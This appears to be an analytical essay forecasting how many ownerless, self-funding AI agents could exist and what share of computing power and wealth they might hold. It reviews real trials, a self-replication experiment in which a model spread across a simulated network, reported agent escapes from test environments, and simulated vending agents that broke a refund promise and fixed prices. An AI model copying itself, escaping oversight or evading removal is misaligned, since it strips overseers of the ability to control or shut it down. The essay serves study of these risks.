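If the platform adds revenue to the deposit, as this pattern implies, the eight agents earned $1.02 in total, or 2 per cent of what they spent. Some of that revenue could have come from their owners trying out the service. All eight were the same age and started with the same sum, so they may well have belonged to one person.

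The agents lasted as long as they did because they cost an average of only 17 cents a day, at which rate $15 lasts about 12 weeks. According to the platform's promotional text, many agents earn money and an agent that covers its costs can run indefinitely, but the text doesn't name one that covers its costs.

build or die's *The Graveyard* listed 66 stopped agents in spring 2026. Of the first 20 on the list, six ran out of money and their owners killed five. The platform gives no cause for the other nine. One agent, base-bridge, woke up 950 times and never got a single call. Another, paid-api-2, had received one call when its owner stopped it. The list can't provide a failure rate because it leaves out every agent that was still running, but it does show that an owner's decision ended nearly as many of these agents as an empty account did.

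### Spore.fun

The Phala Network team built Spore.fun, which opened in December 2024. Each new agent launched its own meme coin, promoted it on the social network X, and used the proceeds to rent a trusted execution environment from Phala. An agent whose coin reached a total value of $500,000 could create offspring. One whose coin did not reach that value within a set period, such as 14 days, had to shut itself down and leave any remaining money to a common treasury.

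In *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) followed the project for four months, traced its blockchain transactions and interviewed two of its developers. The original agent had 13 descendants over four further generations, and all of them had died by 18 May 2025. The original was still running and had $114,072 in its wallet, enough in principle to fund an agent that costs $200 a week to run for about 11 years.

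This agent was self-funded in a loose sense. Its income came from people who hoped to resell the coins at a profit, and it depended mostly on market enthusiasm. Traders rushed to buy the coins of its first two offspring, Adam and Eve, almost as soon as they existed. Such money is closer to a fundraising round than to revenue. It can arrive all at once and never again, and Hu and Rong mention a "meme-coin winter" after the boom.

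The agents also needed a lot of human help. The developers had to redesign the launch procedure twice because automated traders called snipers bought up new coins as soon as they appeared, leaving little for ordinary buyers. X capped each account at 2,400 posts a day and required a verified phone number from users of its developer interface.

The original agent was rich, and its money was hard to steal because nobody could read the private keys inside the sealed hardware. But it still had an owner, because the developers could terminate any agent with a kill switch.

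### What happened to Sami

Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* describes a Japanese research team that gave six agents $600 each and left them on their own. In this account, five ran out of money, while the sixth, Sami, survived by freelancing and selling books. Enterprise DNA warns that the story comes from a single thread on X.

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), the researchers' own report, contradicts most of it. The six agents ran on a mixture of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Gemma models, and none earned enough to keep going before its $600 ran out. From 9 May the researchers paid a basic income of $15 a day to keep the agents running, and the experiment with all six was still under way in mid-June. The researchers also opened accounts for the agents, repaired faults, made changes the agents asked for, and could halt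 any of them.

The best-known figures come from the blog of Sami, an agent that writes as samiopenlife. *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned* calculates the spending by multiplying 79 days by a budget of $30 a day. But an earlier post, *What $15 a Day Buys You*, gives a budget of $15 a day and a total of $870 after 58 days, and *The paper got rejected* (2026) already gave the $2,370 figure on day 75.

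The researchers' report suggests a lower total. Sami started with $600 on 27 March, and an allowance of $15 a day from 9 May to day 79 adds $540. If nobody topped up the account before 9 May, the total is $1,140, about half the blog's figure.

On either total, Sami's earnings covered less than 5 per cent of its costs, and the researchers paid the rest. They may also have been responsible for the $50, which Sami described as payment from an early client for a bot called Mention Guardian. Masumori and colleagues describe a $5 book sale in mid-June as the first income that any of their agents had earned outside an assigned task, which implies that the researchers had assigned the work on the bot.

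In *Day 6*, writing as sami openlife, Sami announced its only job, as a founding member of Their Inc. Masumori is affiliated with the company, so this job was not with a stranger either. If the $5 sale was Sami's only independent income in the first 85 days, it had earned enough to pay for eight hours of its allowance.

In its first four days, the agent published 17 articles, which got 35 views and earned no money, according to the early accounts it wrote as sami openlife. It later bid for jobs on the NEAR Agent Market, where clients rejected every bid, and listed itself on a site called ClawGig, which brought no work.

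Later reports don't change this picture much. *Three signs on the same cliff*, by samiopenlife, shows that Sami was still running and advertising its $5 book on day 99, and Enterprise DNA reports that it was still running after five months. Neither source gives its income. Five agents may have stopped over the summer if the researchers ended the allowance, and Sami may have begun to support itself, but no published account shows either. Sami would need to sell about 90 copies of its book a month to replace $15 a day.

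### Shops and vending machines with a sponsor

An agent has a much easier start if a company gives it premises, stock and customers. In the best-known test of this kind, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the company and Andon Labs, which evaluates AI systems, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The agent lost money. According to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025), mischievous employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

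A similar trial at a newspaper's offices began with $1,000. According to Futurism, the agent ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

Results improved with newer models. By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, and its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) put their total sales at more than $14,000. That figure is before costs, and the agents could pay Andon Labs a fee to restock the machines or help with orders.

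*Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a summary of a later company post, reports that the leading models could run a vending machine at a profit by the end of 2025. This is the best evidence from any of the trials that an agent can cover its costs by serving ordinary customers. However, the claim comes without financial accounts, and it is unclear whether the profit was calculated after paying for inference.

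Andon Labs then moved on to harder businesses. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes its expansion from a single machine to shops and cafés within a year. In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by a Claude-based agent called Luna. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna had $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, and that it predicted it would do so in three months.

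Luna found contractors and hired staff, but it also ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the employees' bathroom and then put them on sale. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) adds that Luna's scheduling mistakes kept the shop closed for three days.

By September the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, a loss of about $8,000 a month. At that rate, the money would run out around spring 2027. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter who found no other customers and revenue far below the cost of the AI model alone.

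The company's café in Stockholm has done no better. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* reports that the café lost $6,000 under Gemini before GPT replaced it. Both businesses have to pay rent and wages, which a vending machine in someone else's office mostly avoids.

Andon Labs also had four models run internet radio stations, each with $20 to start. All four soon spent the money, and the only sponsorship any of them found was worth $45, according to Feedbagel.

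### The simulated version

Vending-Bench 2, also by Andon Labs, tests the same skills without real money. A model runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year and has to negotiate with suppliers, set prices and deal with late deliveries and demands for refunds. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the score is the money balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 led in early 2026 with $8,017, ahead of Gemini 3 with $5,478 and GPT-5.2 with $3,591. By August, the top balance was Claude Opus 5's $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Three models ran competing machines in that version, so the figure isn't strictly comparable with the earlier ones. Even $11,182 is less than a fifth of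 the $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could make.

The scores may also overstate what a real machine would earn, because the models sometimes behaved in ways that would lose customers. Opus 4.6 promised a refund for an expired chocolate bar and never paid it, and it agreed with a competitor to fix the price of bottled water. A real seller that did these things could face complaints, a ban or a fine, which are particularly hard to resolve without a person.

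### Why most of the agents earned so little

Apart from those running shops, most of the agents tried to sell articles, small programs or simple data services. These are what language models produce most easily, so anyone who wants them can get them from their own model for about the same price. The agents on Build or Die offered information that was largely free elsewhere, and almost nobody requested it.

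Platforms blocked some agents before they could find out whether there was a market. The publishing site dev.to banned Sami after about a month and the Japanese site Zenn suspended it, both without giving a reason. Fortune Cat reported that dev.to bans anyone who posts more than two articles a day. Sami had posted 14 there in its first four days, so it may have been banned for spamming, as a human author might have been. Other barriers affect agents in particular. Masumori and colleagues list phone verification and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep software out.

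Masumori and colleagues blame both the agents and their surroundings. The agents had almost no way to earn money on the internet, but they were also much worse at finding useful work for themselves than at doing assigned tasks. In late April the researchers removed a default instruction not to pursue self-preservation or acquire resources, and began describing the agents as artificial life. The agents then did far more on their own initiative, but earned nothing from it until the $5 sale in June. The researchers made several changes around the same time, so the effect of each is uncertain.

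Which of these problems is larger matters to a forecast. Better models would help an agent choose what to sell, but they can't give it a phone number or a good location. Andon Labs had already arranged the location, equipment and first customers for the vending machines, and better models were apparently enough to turn a loss into a profit. This supports the idea that an agent does better if its developer sets up the business before giving up control. By contrast, *$600 to Live* (sami openlife, 2026) describes how Sami had to start with $600 and an instruction to live freely.

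Most of the agents also ran only as long as a sponsor paid for them. The Daimon network, a group of agents that were supposed to trade and evolve together, had 38 registered members. *Network Post-Mortem* (2026), written by thoth, one of those agents, reports that the network lost 1.365 ETH (Ethereum's currency) on 28 February 2026 and that most operators then stopped running their agents. Thoth was still running because its operator kept paying.

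### Which results reach the public

Published trials are a poor sample of all attempts. Someone who gives $25 to an agent that fails has little reason to write about it, while a platform that sells hosting has good reason to advertise an agent that earns. Sami's story became more impressive as it spread, and Enterprise DNA's version left out the allowance that had kept Sami running. Also, only agents that are still running can write about their own survival.

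Some successes may also go unreported. Anyone whose agent has found a profitable niche would attract competitors by describing it, and an agent without an owner could attract people who want to shut it down by publicizing its success. The lack of published successes is therefore stronger evidence about experiments meant to be public than about agents in general.

The trials are also small. If each of the six OpenLife agents had a 9 per cent chance of supporting itself, the estimated chance that one of the best current models could set up a business, all six would still have failed 57 per cent of the time. With a 39 per cent chance each, they would all have failed about one time in twenty. Both calculations treat the agents as independent, but they shared a design and published on some of the same sites, so their failures are even weaker evidence.

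Many of the budgets were tiny too. In *I'm an AI with $25 and a mission*, Elif describes three failures in 48 hours by an agent that needed its owner's approval for every experiment. These failures show that making money quickly is hard, but they are little evidence of how an agent would do with a few thousand dollars and several months to look for customers.

Finally, many of the results are out of date. Project Vend began with Claude Sonnet 3.7, and OpenLife's agents ran on models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Between March 2026, when the OpenLife trial began, and November, METR's time horizons grew enough to raise the estimated chance of completing a 160-hour plan from about 1.4 per cent to 9 per cent. Repeating the experiment with the newest models could therefore give considerably better results, although Andon Market was still losing money in September.

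More data may soon come from Pion, the platform on which Andon Labs' agents run their businesses. In September 2026, Andon Labs began offering outsiders access through a waiting list, in order to see many more kinds of business than it could run itself. Pion's users still own the businesses they hand over, so the results should help show how often agents with owners can fund themselves.

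## How many there could be, given copying, removal and available computing power

Probably no more than a few hundred ownerless agents exist today. Their number could reach hundreds of thousands within about three years, but only if agents copy themselves faster than bankruptcy and shutdowns remove them. There is no public evidence that agents are doing this yet. The main forecast of their number, Ånestrand's *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025), put it at about 100,000 by November 2026, which was almost certainly far too high.

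### Arrivals, copies and losses

New ownerless agents arrive when people release or abandon them, when they escape, and when existing ones make copies. They leave when they run out of money, or when someone shuts them down, freezes their funds or takes them back. If $N_t$ is the number running in month *t*, then

$$N_{t+1}=N_t+A+(c-b-r)\,N_t$$

Here *A* is the number of agents that arrive each month by release, abandonment and escape, *c* is the average number of copies an agent makes in a month, *b* is the fraction that go bankrupt, and *r* is the removal rate. Each running copy counts as one agent if it is ownerless too.

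Without copying, the population settles at the size where arrivals equal losses. Suppose that 150 agents arrive each month, and that 30 per cent of all agents go bankrupt and 20 per cent are removed each month. The population then settles at 300, the upper estimate for today, and the average agent lasts two months. Nobody has measured any of these rates, so they only illustrate how the model works.

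The population can grow without limit in this equation only if

$$c>b+r$$

In other words, the average agent must make more than one copy of itself before it stops. If copying is slower than that, the population still rises but levels off at $A/(b+r-c)$. With 0.3 copies per agent per month, the population would settle at 750 instead of 300.

### A growing case and a shrinking case

Suppose each agent starts making an average of 0.7 copies a month, so that copying exceeds losses by 20 per cent of the population each month. In the growing case, nothing else changes. In the shrinking case, companies and governments respond after a year by raising the removal rate from 20 to 60 per cent a month.

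| Month | Growing case | Shrinking case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 300 |
| 12 | 8,600 | 8,600 |
| 24 | 83,000 | 1,300 |
| 36 | 743,000 | 790 |

The growing population passes a million after about 38 months. The shrinking one never falls below 750, because new agents keep arriving. Bringing it closer to zero would require fewer releases and escapes, or even faster removal.

Small changes in the rates make a large difference. If each agent made 0.6 copies a month instead of 0.7, the growing case would reach only about 54,000 agents after three years.

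Growth must also slow as computing power becomes hard to get. A simple way to include this is to replace *c* with

$$c\left(1-\frac{N_t}{M}\right)$$

where *M* is the number of agents that could run on all the computing power available to them. The population stops growing when new copies only just replace the agents that are lost, which happens well before the machines run out. With the rates in the growing case and room for a million agents, it would level off at about 286,000.

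### What a copy costs

An agent that pays for its computing can copy itself only as fast as it can save. If running a cheap model costs $200 a week and each copy needs four weeks of funding to start, a copy costs $800. Making 0.7 copies a month would require a monthly surplus of $560. Most of the agents in the published trials earned almost nothing from strangers, so the copying rate of self-funded agents today is probably close to zero. Copies that sell the same service would also compete with each other, reducing the surplus as their number grew.

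To copy itself, an agent that rents its model from a provider needs to copy only its instructions, memory and keys, which take up little space. An agent that runs its own model must also copy the weights. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, experts point out that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would attract attention. One of them, Watkins, thinks it isn't currently feasible for a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos to replicate itself.

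Smaller models can already do much of what self-replication requires. Using RepliBench, a set of 86 tests, Black, Stickland and colleagues found that five leading models posed no credible threat of self-replication, although they succeeded at many of the components. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes a newer experiment, which Anthropic published in October 2026. The researchers put an AI program on one of eight machines in a simulated network and told it to spread. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models completed individual steps but not the whole sequence. Anthropic expected a small model to match GLM-5.2 by the end of the year, based on how fast such models had improved.

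Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, objected that the experiment was designed to succeed. The researchers' own software launched the programs, and the target machines didn't require a password. The objection is fair for real networks, since the test doesn't estimate how often copying would succeed there. It does show that a freely available model can carry out the steps of copying when there are few obstacles.

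### Weaker models, or models that someone can withdraw

An ownerless agent has to choose between an open-weight model, which nobody can take away, and the best model on the market. Nolan notes that the largest models have to run in data centres, where their developers can monitor them and shut them down.

Open-weight models trail the leading models by some months. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), GLM-5.2 rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as an agent when it came out in June, and cost roughly half as much to run. But by July, Claude Fable 5 was completing almost twice as much freelance work as Opus 4.8. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai may have trained GLM-5.2 on the outputs of both American models without permission. If so, the lag depends partly on whether American companies can prevent such training.

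A lag of a few months matters a lot when time horizons double every 3.6 months. If the best public model has a horizon of 27 hours, a model six months behind has a horizon of about 8.5 hours. Under the Weibull model with κ at 0.7, the lagging model has about a 0.4 per cent chance of completing a 160-hour plan to set up a business, compared with 9 per cent for the best model. Agents on open-weight models would reach any given level of ability six months later, and their competitors would have improved further by then.

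Renting a better model avoids this handicap but raises the removal rate. The provider could also cut off every agent using its model at about the same time, so a population could look stable for months and then lose most of its members in a day.

### What the removal rate depends on

Providers and issuers can remove an agent in three main ways. A cloud company or exchange can close its account after an identity check, a stablecoin issuer can freeze its tokens, and a provider can shut down its server or withdraw its model. If *i*, *f* and *s* are the monthly chances of each, and they are independent, the removal rate is

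$$r=1-(1-i)(1-f)(1-s)$$

If an agent's monthly chances of removal from three separate causes are 5, 3 and 13 per cent, the last being shutdown by providers, the overall removal rate is about 20 per cent a month, as in the growing case. To reach the 60 per cent in the shrinking case without changing the other two chances, providers would have to shut down about 57 per cent of the agents every month.

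Identity checks can also stop new copies from getting started. In the growing case, blocking 29 per cent of copies would reduce copying to the level of losses. Checks on new accounts could therefore end the growth without anyone finding the agents already running.

These checks apply mainly to companies that handle other people's money. Allen and colleagues cite US guidance from 2013 that classifies crypto exchangers and administrators, but not ordinary users, as money transmitters. An agent can therefore open a wallet without identifying itself, but may face a check when it exchanges tokens for dollars or rents a server. Freezes are even narrower, because a stablecoin's issuer can block only money held in that coin.

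Removal also changes which agents are left. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 agents are removed at a rate of 60 per cent a month, and the other 500, which are harder to find or shut down, at 10 per cent. The average removal rate starts at 35 per cent. After three months without copying or new arrivals, about 400 agents remain, nearly all from the second group, and the average rate has fallen to 14 per cent even though nobody has relaxed their efforts. A removal rate measured early would therefore overstate the rate in later months.

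Governments and companies would also presumably pursue the most harmful agents first. An agent that sells translations and pays its bills might last much longer than one that steals, so the average removal rate could be a poor guide to how long a law-abiding agent survives.

### The Rogue Replication Timeline

Alvin Ånestrand's *Rogue Replication Timeline* (May 2025) is an alternative to *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid AI progress, and diverges from it in mid-2026. In Ånestrand's scenario, "rogue AIs" are self-replicating systems that operate without human oversight.

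In the scenario, a developer builds the first model that can sustain itself in early 2026, and the first wave of rogue AIs follows about six months later, when a sufficiently capable model becomes open source. Some people deploy it carelessly, and others release copies on purpose, often with some cryptocurrency and instructions to make money. About 100,000 instances are running by November 2026, and about 1 million by early 2027, after a stolen, much stronger model goes on sale.

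Governments respond by making it a crime in many countries to pay a rogue AI, and by requiring cloud companies to run thorough identity checks. The population keeps growing because many agents get around the checks, often with people's help. In a later comment, Ånestrand put the limit at a few million instances, because the stronger model needs too much computing power for more to run.

To go from 100,000 to 1 million in about five months, the number of agents would have to grow by 58 per cent a month, far faster than in the growing case above. If half of all agents disappeared each month, each agent would have to make about 1.1 copies a month to keep up that growth.

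Many of these rogue AIs would not count as ownerless. In the scenario, about 70 per cent of them are trying to earn money, and most of those pay the people or companies that deployed them, who therefore have a claim on the surplus. The table adjusts the November 2026 figure to include only ownerless agents. The low estimate assumes that a tenth of the money-earners keep their earnings, and the high estimate assumes that half do.

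| Goal | Share | Rogue AIs | Ownerless, low | Ownerless, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earning money | 70% | 70,000 | 7,000 | 35,000 |
| Cyberwarfare | 20% | 20,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Miscellaneous | 7% | 7,000 | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Destructive | 3% | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Total | 100% | 100,000 | 17,000 | 45,000 |

The table leaves out the cyberwarfare agents, which start with state resources and work for a state, on the assumption that the state can still direct them. If the state can't direct them and takes no money from them, up to 20,000 more agents would qualify. The miscellaneous group includes agents that people told to help as many people as possible or to do whatever the agents wanted. Some of these probably have principals too, so even the low estimate may be too high.

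By early 2027, cyberwarfare's share rises to 25 per cent. If the other goals kept their relative sizes, about 160,000 to 420,000 of the million rogue AIs would be ownerless.

### Checking the forecast against November 2026

Nobody has reported a population of self-supporting rogue AIs anywhere near this size. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) counted three major cases of agents evading containment by September. In October, Sourbut wrote in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026) that AI agents had broken out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems, but that full escape remained hypothetical.

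The largest known incident would barely affect the count. Coleman (2026) reports in *AI Agents Already Escaped Their Cages*, a personal newsletter, that nearly 700 OpenAI agents escaped a test environment in July and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face for more than two days. Even if all of them had been ownerless for two days, they would add only about four to the average number of ownerless agents over the year. If they ran on OpenAI's own servers, as agents in a test normally do, the company could have switched them off, so they would not count as ownerless.

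Other headlines about escaped AI don't describe self-sustaining agents either. *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories* (Miner, 2026) sorts them into escapes from a test environment, badly configured tests, software that trusted an agent too much, and a controlled study. In four incidents at Anthropic, Claude reached real systems because a test meant to be offline was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic searched its test transcripts for other incidents and found none as severe.

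Some cases could still be hidden. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that methods for detecting a loss of control have not kept pace with what AI can do. Companies also may not disclose everything they find. Coleman reports that California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, alleging that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing and told the public about 27 of those cases.

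A hidden population of 100,000 is much less plausible. At $200 a week each, those agents would spend $20 million a week on computing, about 26 times the average weekly value of all the x402 payments TRM Labs measured. Agents could pay in other ways or use stolen computing, but customers, cloud companies and victims would probably notice so many of them. In the scenario, though, people know about the agents by November, when governments have teams hunting rogue AIs and the public has already briefly panicked.

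The forecast was therefore much too high. Even the low recount of 17,000 is more than 50 times today's upper estimate of 300. If 10 per cent of working registered agents were ownerless instead of 1 per cent, the upper estimate would be 3,000, and the low recount would still be nearly six times that.

The scenario was more accurate about technology. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, about when the scenario has a capable open-weight model appear, and a few months later it could copy itself across a simulated network. The copies seem to lack a way to pay their bills and large numbers of people who want to launch them. If so, the forecast may be early rather than wrong, and rising time horizons could change the copying rate quickly. In the growing case, the population would reach 100,000 about 25 months after copying began.

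### From a count to a share of computing power

A count of agents becomes a share of computing power once there is a figure for how much each one uses:

$$s_C=\frac{N\times h}{C}$$

Here *N* is the number of instances, *h* is the average number of H100-equivalents each uses, and *C* is the world stock.

About 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025, including about 10.7 million added that year. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that new capacity is doubling every nine months, or growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the world would add about 27 million in 2026, for a total of 43 million. A Stanford report, as described by Business Today (2026), gives 17.1 million for early 2026 and growth of 3.3 times a year, which would mean 56 million by early 2027. The figures below use 50 million.

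The number of chips per instance is much less certain. A large model may need all eight chips of a typical server just to hold its weights. But the server loads the weights only once and can then process requests from many agents together. Each agent needs some memory for its own task, and sharing the server slows them all, but an agent leaves the chips free while it waits for a web page or a customer. The same eight-chip server might therefore run one agent or 80, so the number of chips per instance could be 8 or 0.1.

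Prices give a rough check on how much hardware an agent uses. If an H100 rents for about $2 an hour, an agent that spends $1 an hour on inference uses at most about half a chip, since the provider has other costs to cover.

| Instances | 8 chips each | 1 chip each | 0.1 chips each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.005% | 0.0006% | 0.00006% |
| 100,000 | 1.6% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 1 million | 16% | 2% | 0.2% |
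| 3 million | 48% | 6% | 0.6% |

A few million rogue AIs could use half of the world's AI computing power or less than 1 per cent of it, depending on how many chips each one needs. The larger figure is implausible, because even a million agents at eight chips each would need nearly five times the computing power OpenAI used at the end of 2025. At 0.1 chips each, a million agents would need 100,000 H100-equivalents, about as much as OpenAI had at the end of 2023.

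These shares are not adjusted for model quality. Suppose that ownerless agents use 1 per cent of the computing power, everyone else runs the best models, and quality is proportional to time horizon. If the agents run open-weight models that are six months behind the best, their share of capability would be about 0.3 per cent.

### How high the ceiling is

Turning the calculation round gives the ceiling, *M*, in the growth equation. If ownerless agents can obtain a fraction *a* of the world stock, then

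$$M=\frac{a\times C}{h}$$

One per cent of 50 million H100-equivalents is 500,000, enough for about 62,000 agents at eight chips each, 500,000 at one chip each, or 5 million at a tenth of a chip each. Ånestrand's limit of a few million is therefore reasonable if agents can obtain around 1 per cent of the world's chips and dozens of them can share a server. It is far too high if each agent needs its own server, and it could be too low if future models need less computing power for the same work.

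The ceiling also rises over time. If new capacity keeps doubling every nine months, the world stock will more than double in 2027, and the same 1 per cent will support more than twice as many agents.

Income would probably limit the number of agents long before the supply of chips did. An agent that costs $200 a week to run needs $10,400 a year, so a million of them would have to earn $10.4 billion a year together. The x402 payments TRM Labs measured came to about $39.5 million a year, which would support only about 3,800 agents even if they received all of it. Agents can earn in other ways, but a million of them would need a market hundreds of times larger than x402 has been so far.

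The main exception is an agent that runs on other people's devices without paying. Anthropic's researchers split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each, and the model worked, though slowly. Anthropic expects that the number of devices infected by such a self-copying program would double every few days. If it doubled every four days, 15 devices would become 3 million in about ten weeks, enough to run 200,000 copies of the model. The program would never go bankrupt, because the owners of the devices would pay for the electricity. It would also be hard to remove because "there's no centralized point to shut off", as Anthropic put it in ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026).

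The calculation assumes that the program keeps finding vulnerable devices at the same rate, but they get harder to find as it spreads. Whether the copies would be ownerless depends on who released them, since a criminal who could still send them orders would be their principal. Even 200,000 ownerless copies on TV boxes would add nothing to the measured share of computing power, because the world total covers only dedicated AI chips.

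## How large a share of wealth they could come to hold

The share of wealth held by ownerless agents depends mostly on how fast their wealth grows compared with everyone else's; their number alone doesn't determine it. Starting from one ten-millionth of the world's wealth, they would reach 1 per cent in about 23 years if their wealth grew 50 percentage points a year faster than human-owned wealth. Their wealth will more likely grow more slowly than human-owned wealth, because agents with owners have the same models and better access to credit and investments. The share would then stay tiny, and its size would depend on how much money people give or lose to ownerless agents each year.

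### How a small share grows

Suppose ownerless agents hold wealth $K_o$, which grows at rate $g_o$, and people and their organisations hold $K_h$, which grows at rate $g_h$. The ratio between the two grows at the difference between the rates:

$$\frac{K_o(t)}{K_h(t)}=\frac{K_o(0)}{K_h(0)}\;e^{(g_o-g_h)\,t}$$

Growth that both groups enjoy cancels out. An agent that doubles its money gains no ground if human wealth doubles over the same period.

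A share *s* corresponds to a ratio of *s* to 1 − *s*, so the time it takes to go from a share $s_0$ to a share $s_1$ is

$$t=\frac{1}{g_o-g_h}\,\ln\frac{s_1/(1-s_1)}{s_0/(1-s_0)}$$

One ten-millionth of the $518 trillion of personal wealth that UBS counted is about $52 million. From there, the times are:

| Difference in growth rates | Years to 1% | Years to 10% | Years to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
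| 10 points a year | 115 | 139 | 161 |
| 50 points a year | 23 | 28 | 32 |
| 100 points a year | 11.5 | 14 | 16 |

These are continuous rates, so a difference of 100 points multiplies the ratio by about 2.7 each year, not by 2.

Reaching the first 1 per cent takes nearly all of the time. With a 50-point difference, ownerless agents would still hold less than 0.02 per cent of all wealth after 15 years, but they would go from 1 per cent to half in nine years. A tiny share is therefore weak evidence that the share will stay tiny. Future share depends on the growth rate, which is much harder to observe than the current share.

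The starting point is high, since it is nearly three-quarters of the $70 million that Doshi estimates agents of all kinds manage. If 300 ownerless agents held about $1,700 each, they would have a billionth of the world's wealth, and all the times in the table would be 46, 9 or 5 years longer, depending on the row.

Early growth rates are also a poor guide to later ones. An agent with $1,000 that saves $100 a month from its work more than doubles its money in a year. Once it has $100,000, the same savings add 1.2 per cent a year. To keep a 50-point lead in growth rate for decades, agents would have to earn exceptional returns on their capital or keep finding profitable work for new copies.

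### Money that people add and take away

The formula leaves out transfers between the two groups. Human wealth becomes ownerless when somebody releases an agent with money in its wallet, or when such an agent steals. It returns to human hands when the police seize it or a developer regains control of the agent.

A simple model can include these flows. It is original to this forecast and doesn't come from the literature, and nobody has measured the rates in it. Let *i* be the fraction of human-owned wealth that becomes ownerless each year, *d* the fraction of ownerless wealth that people seize or reclaim each year, and *h* the gap by which ownerless wealth grows slower than human-owned wealth. The ownerless share then changes at the rate

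$$\frac{ds}{dt}=i\,(1-s)-d\,s-h\,s\,(1-s)$$

The first term is the inflow, the second is removal and the third is the effect of slower growth. While the share is small, it settles near

$$s^{*}\approx\frac{i}{d+h+i}$$

Suppose people recover 30 per cent of ownerless wealth each year and the rest grows 10 points slower than human wealth. If one millionth of human wealth becomes ownerless each year, the share settles at about 2.5 millionths, or $1.3 billion at today's level of wealth. It gets nine-tenths of the way there in about six years. Other inflows give proportionately larger or smaller results:

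| Wealth that becomes ownerless each year | Share it settles at | Amount held |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 0.0000025% | $13 million |
| $518 million | 0.00025% | $1.3 billion |
| $52 billion | 0.025% | $130 billion |
| $2.1 trillion | 1% | $5.2 trillion |

Even the second row may be too high for the near future. An inflow of $518 million is about 13 times the yearly value of all the x402 payments TRM Labs measured.

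Faster removal lowers the result further. If people recovered 20 per cent of ownerless wealth a month, the $518 million inflow would sustain holdings of only about $190 million. The population model uses that rate for the removal of agents in its growing case, but the rate for wealth may differ because money may be harder to recover than a server is to shut down. If an agent stops and nobody else has its key, its coins are lost.

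Removal can also keep the agents' share from rising even when their wealth grows faster than other wealth. With a negligible inflow, the share rises only if the difference in growth rates is larger than the removal rate. Agents that lose 30 per cent of their wealth a year need to grow more than 30 percentage points a year faster, and agents that lose 20 per cent a month need about 270.

Even a permanent lead wouldn't give such agents all wealth. With a lead of 50 percentage points and removal at 30 per cent a year, their share would take about 58 years to reach 1 per cent and would eventually level off at 40 per cent, where the share people recover each year equals the share they lose.

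### Whether wealth leaks to agents

The blogger Beren argues in *capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* that humans would eventually lose their dominant share of wealth even if they lost only a little at a time. If existing owners of capital lose 1 per cent of value to newcomers in every "round" of growth, they lose half their share after 69 rounds. Faster growth makes the rounds shorter, so this would happen sooner.

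The leak arises because owners of capital don't know exactly what each opportunity is worth. To capture all the gains, they would have to charge every borrower or tenant the most that each would pay. They can't do this, especially in new industries, so whoever uses the capital keeps part of the gain and can build up capital of their own. Beren's main example is the European aristocracy, which owned most of the land when the Industrial Revolution began and lost its economic dominance over the next century or two. Landowners who knew the value of their fields for farming didn't know how much a factory built there would earn.

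Beren's conclusion holds only if ownerless wealth doesn't return to human ownership. If 1 per cent of human wealth became ownerless each year and none returned, ownerless agents would hold half of all wealth after 69 years. With the removal rate and growth gap used above, their share would level off at about 2.4 per cent.

The historical leak also went to other people, as when industrialists displaced landowners. Most newcomers in an AI economy could likewise be founders, companies and agents with owners. If the leak were 1 per cent and only a thousandth of it went to ownerless agents, their share would settle at about 0.0025 per cent. Beren accepts that there is little direct economic incentive to build independent agents, and expects them to come from mistakes, hostile people or a gradual increase in autonomy.

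One commenter on the essay thinks humans would keep most capital if AI systems reliably served their owners, even if unaligned systems were legal. The aristocrats lost their dominant share of wealth partly because the industrialists had interests of their own. The aristocrats would have kept their share of capital if an equal share of the industrialists had worked only to enrich them. How much wealth leaks from humans to AI systems therefore depends a great deal on how well developers solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals people intend.

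### What an owner adds

A company can run the same model as an ownerless agent, and the company can also borrow, sign enforceable contracts and buy assets that require a legal identity.

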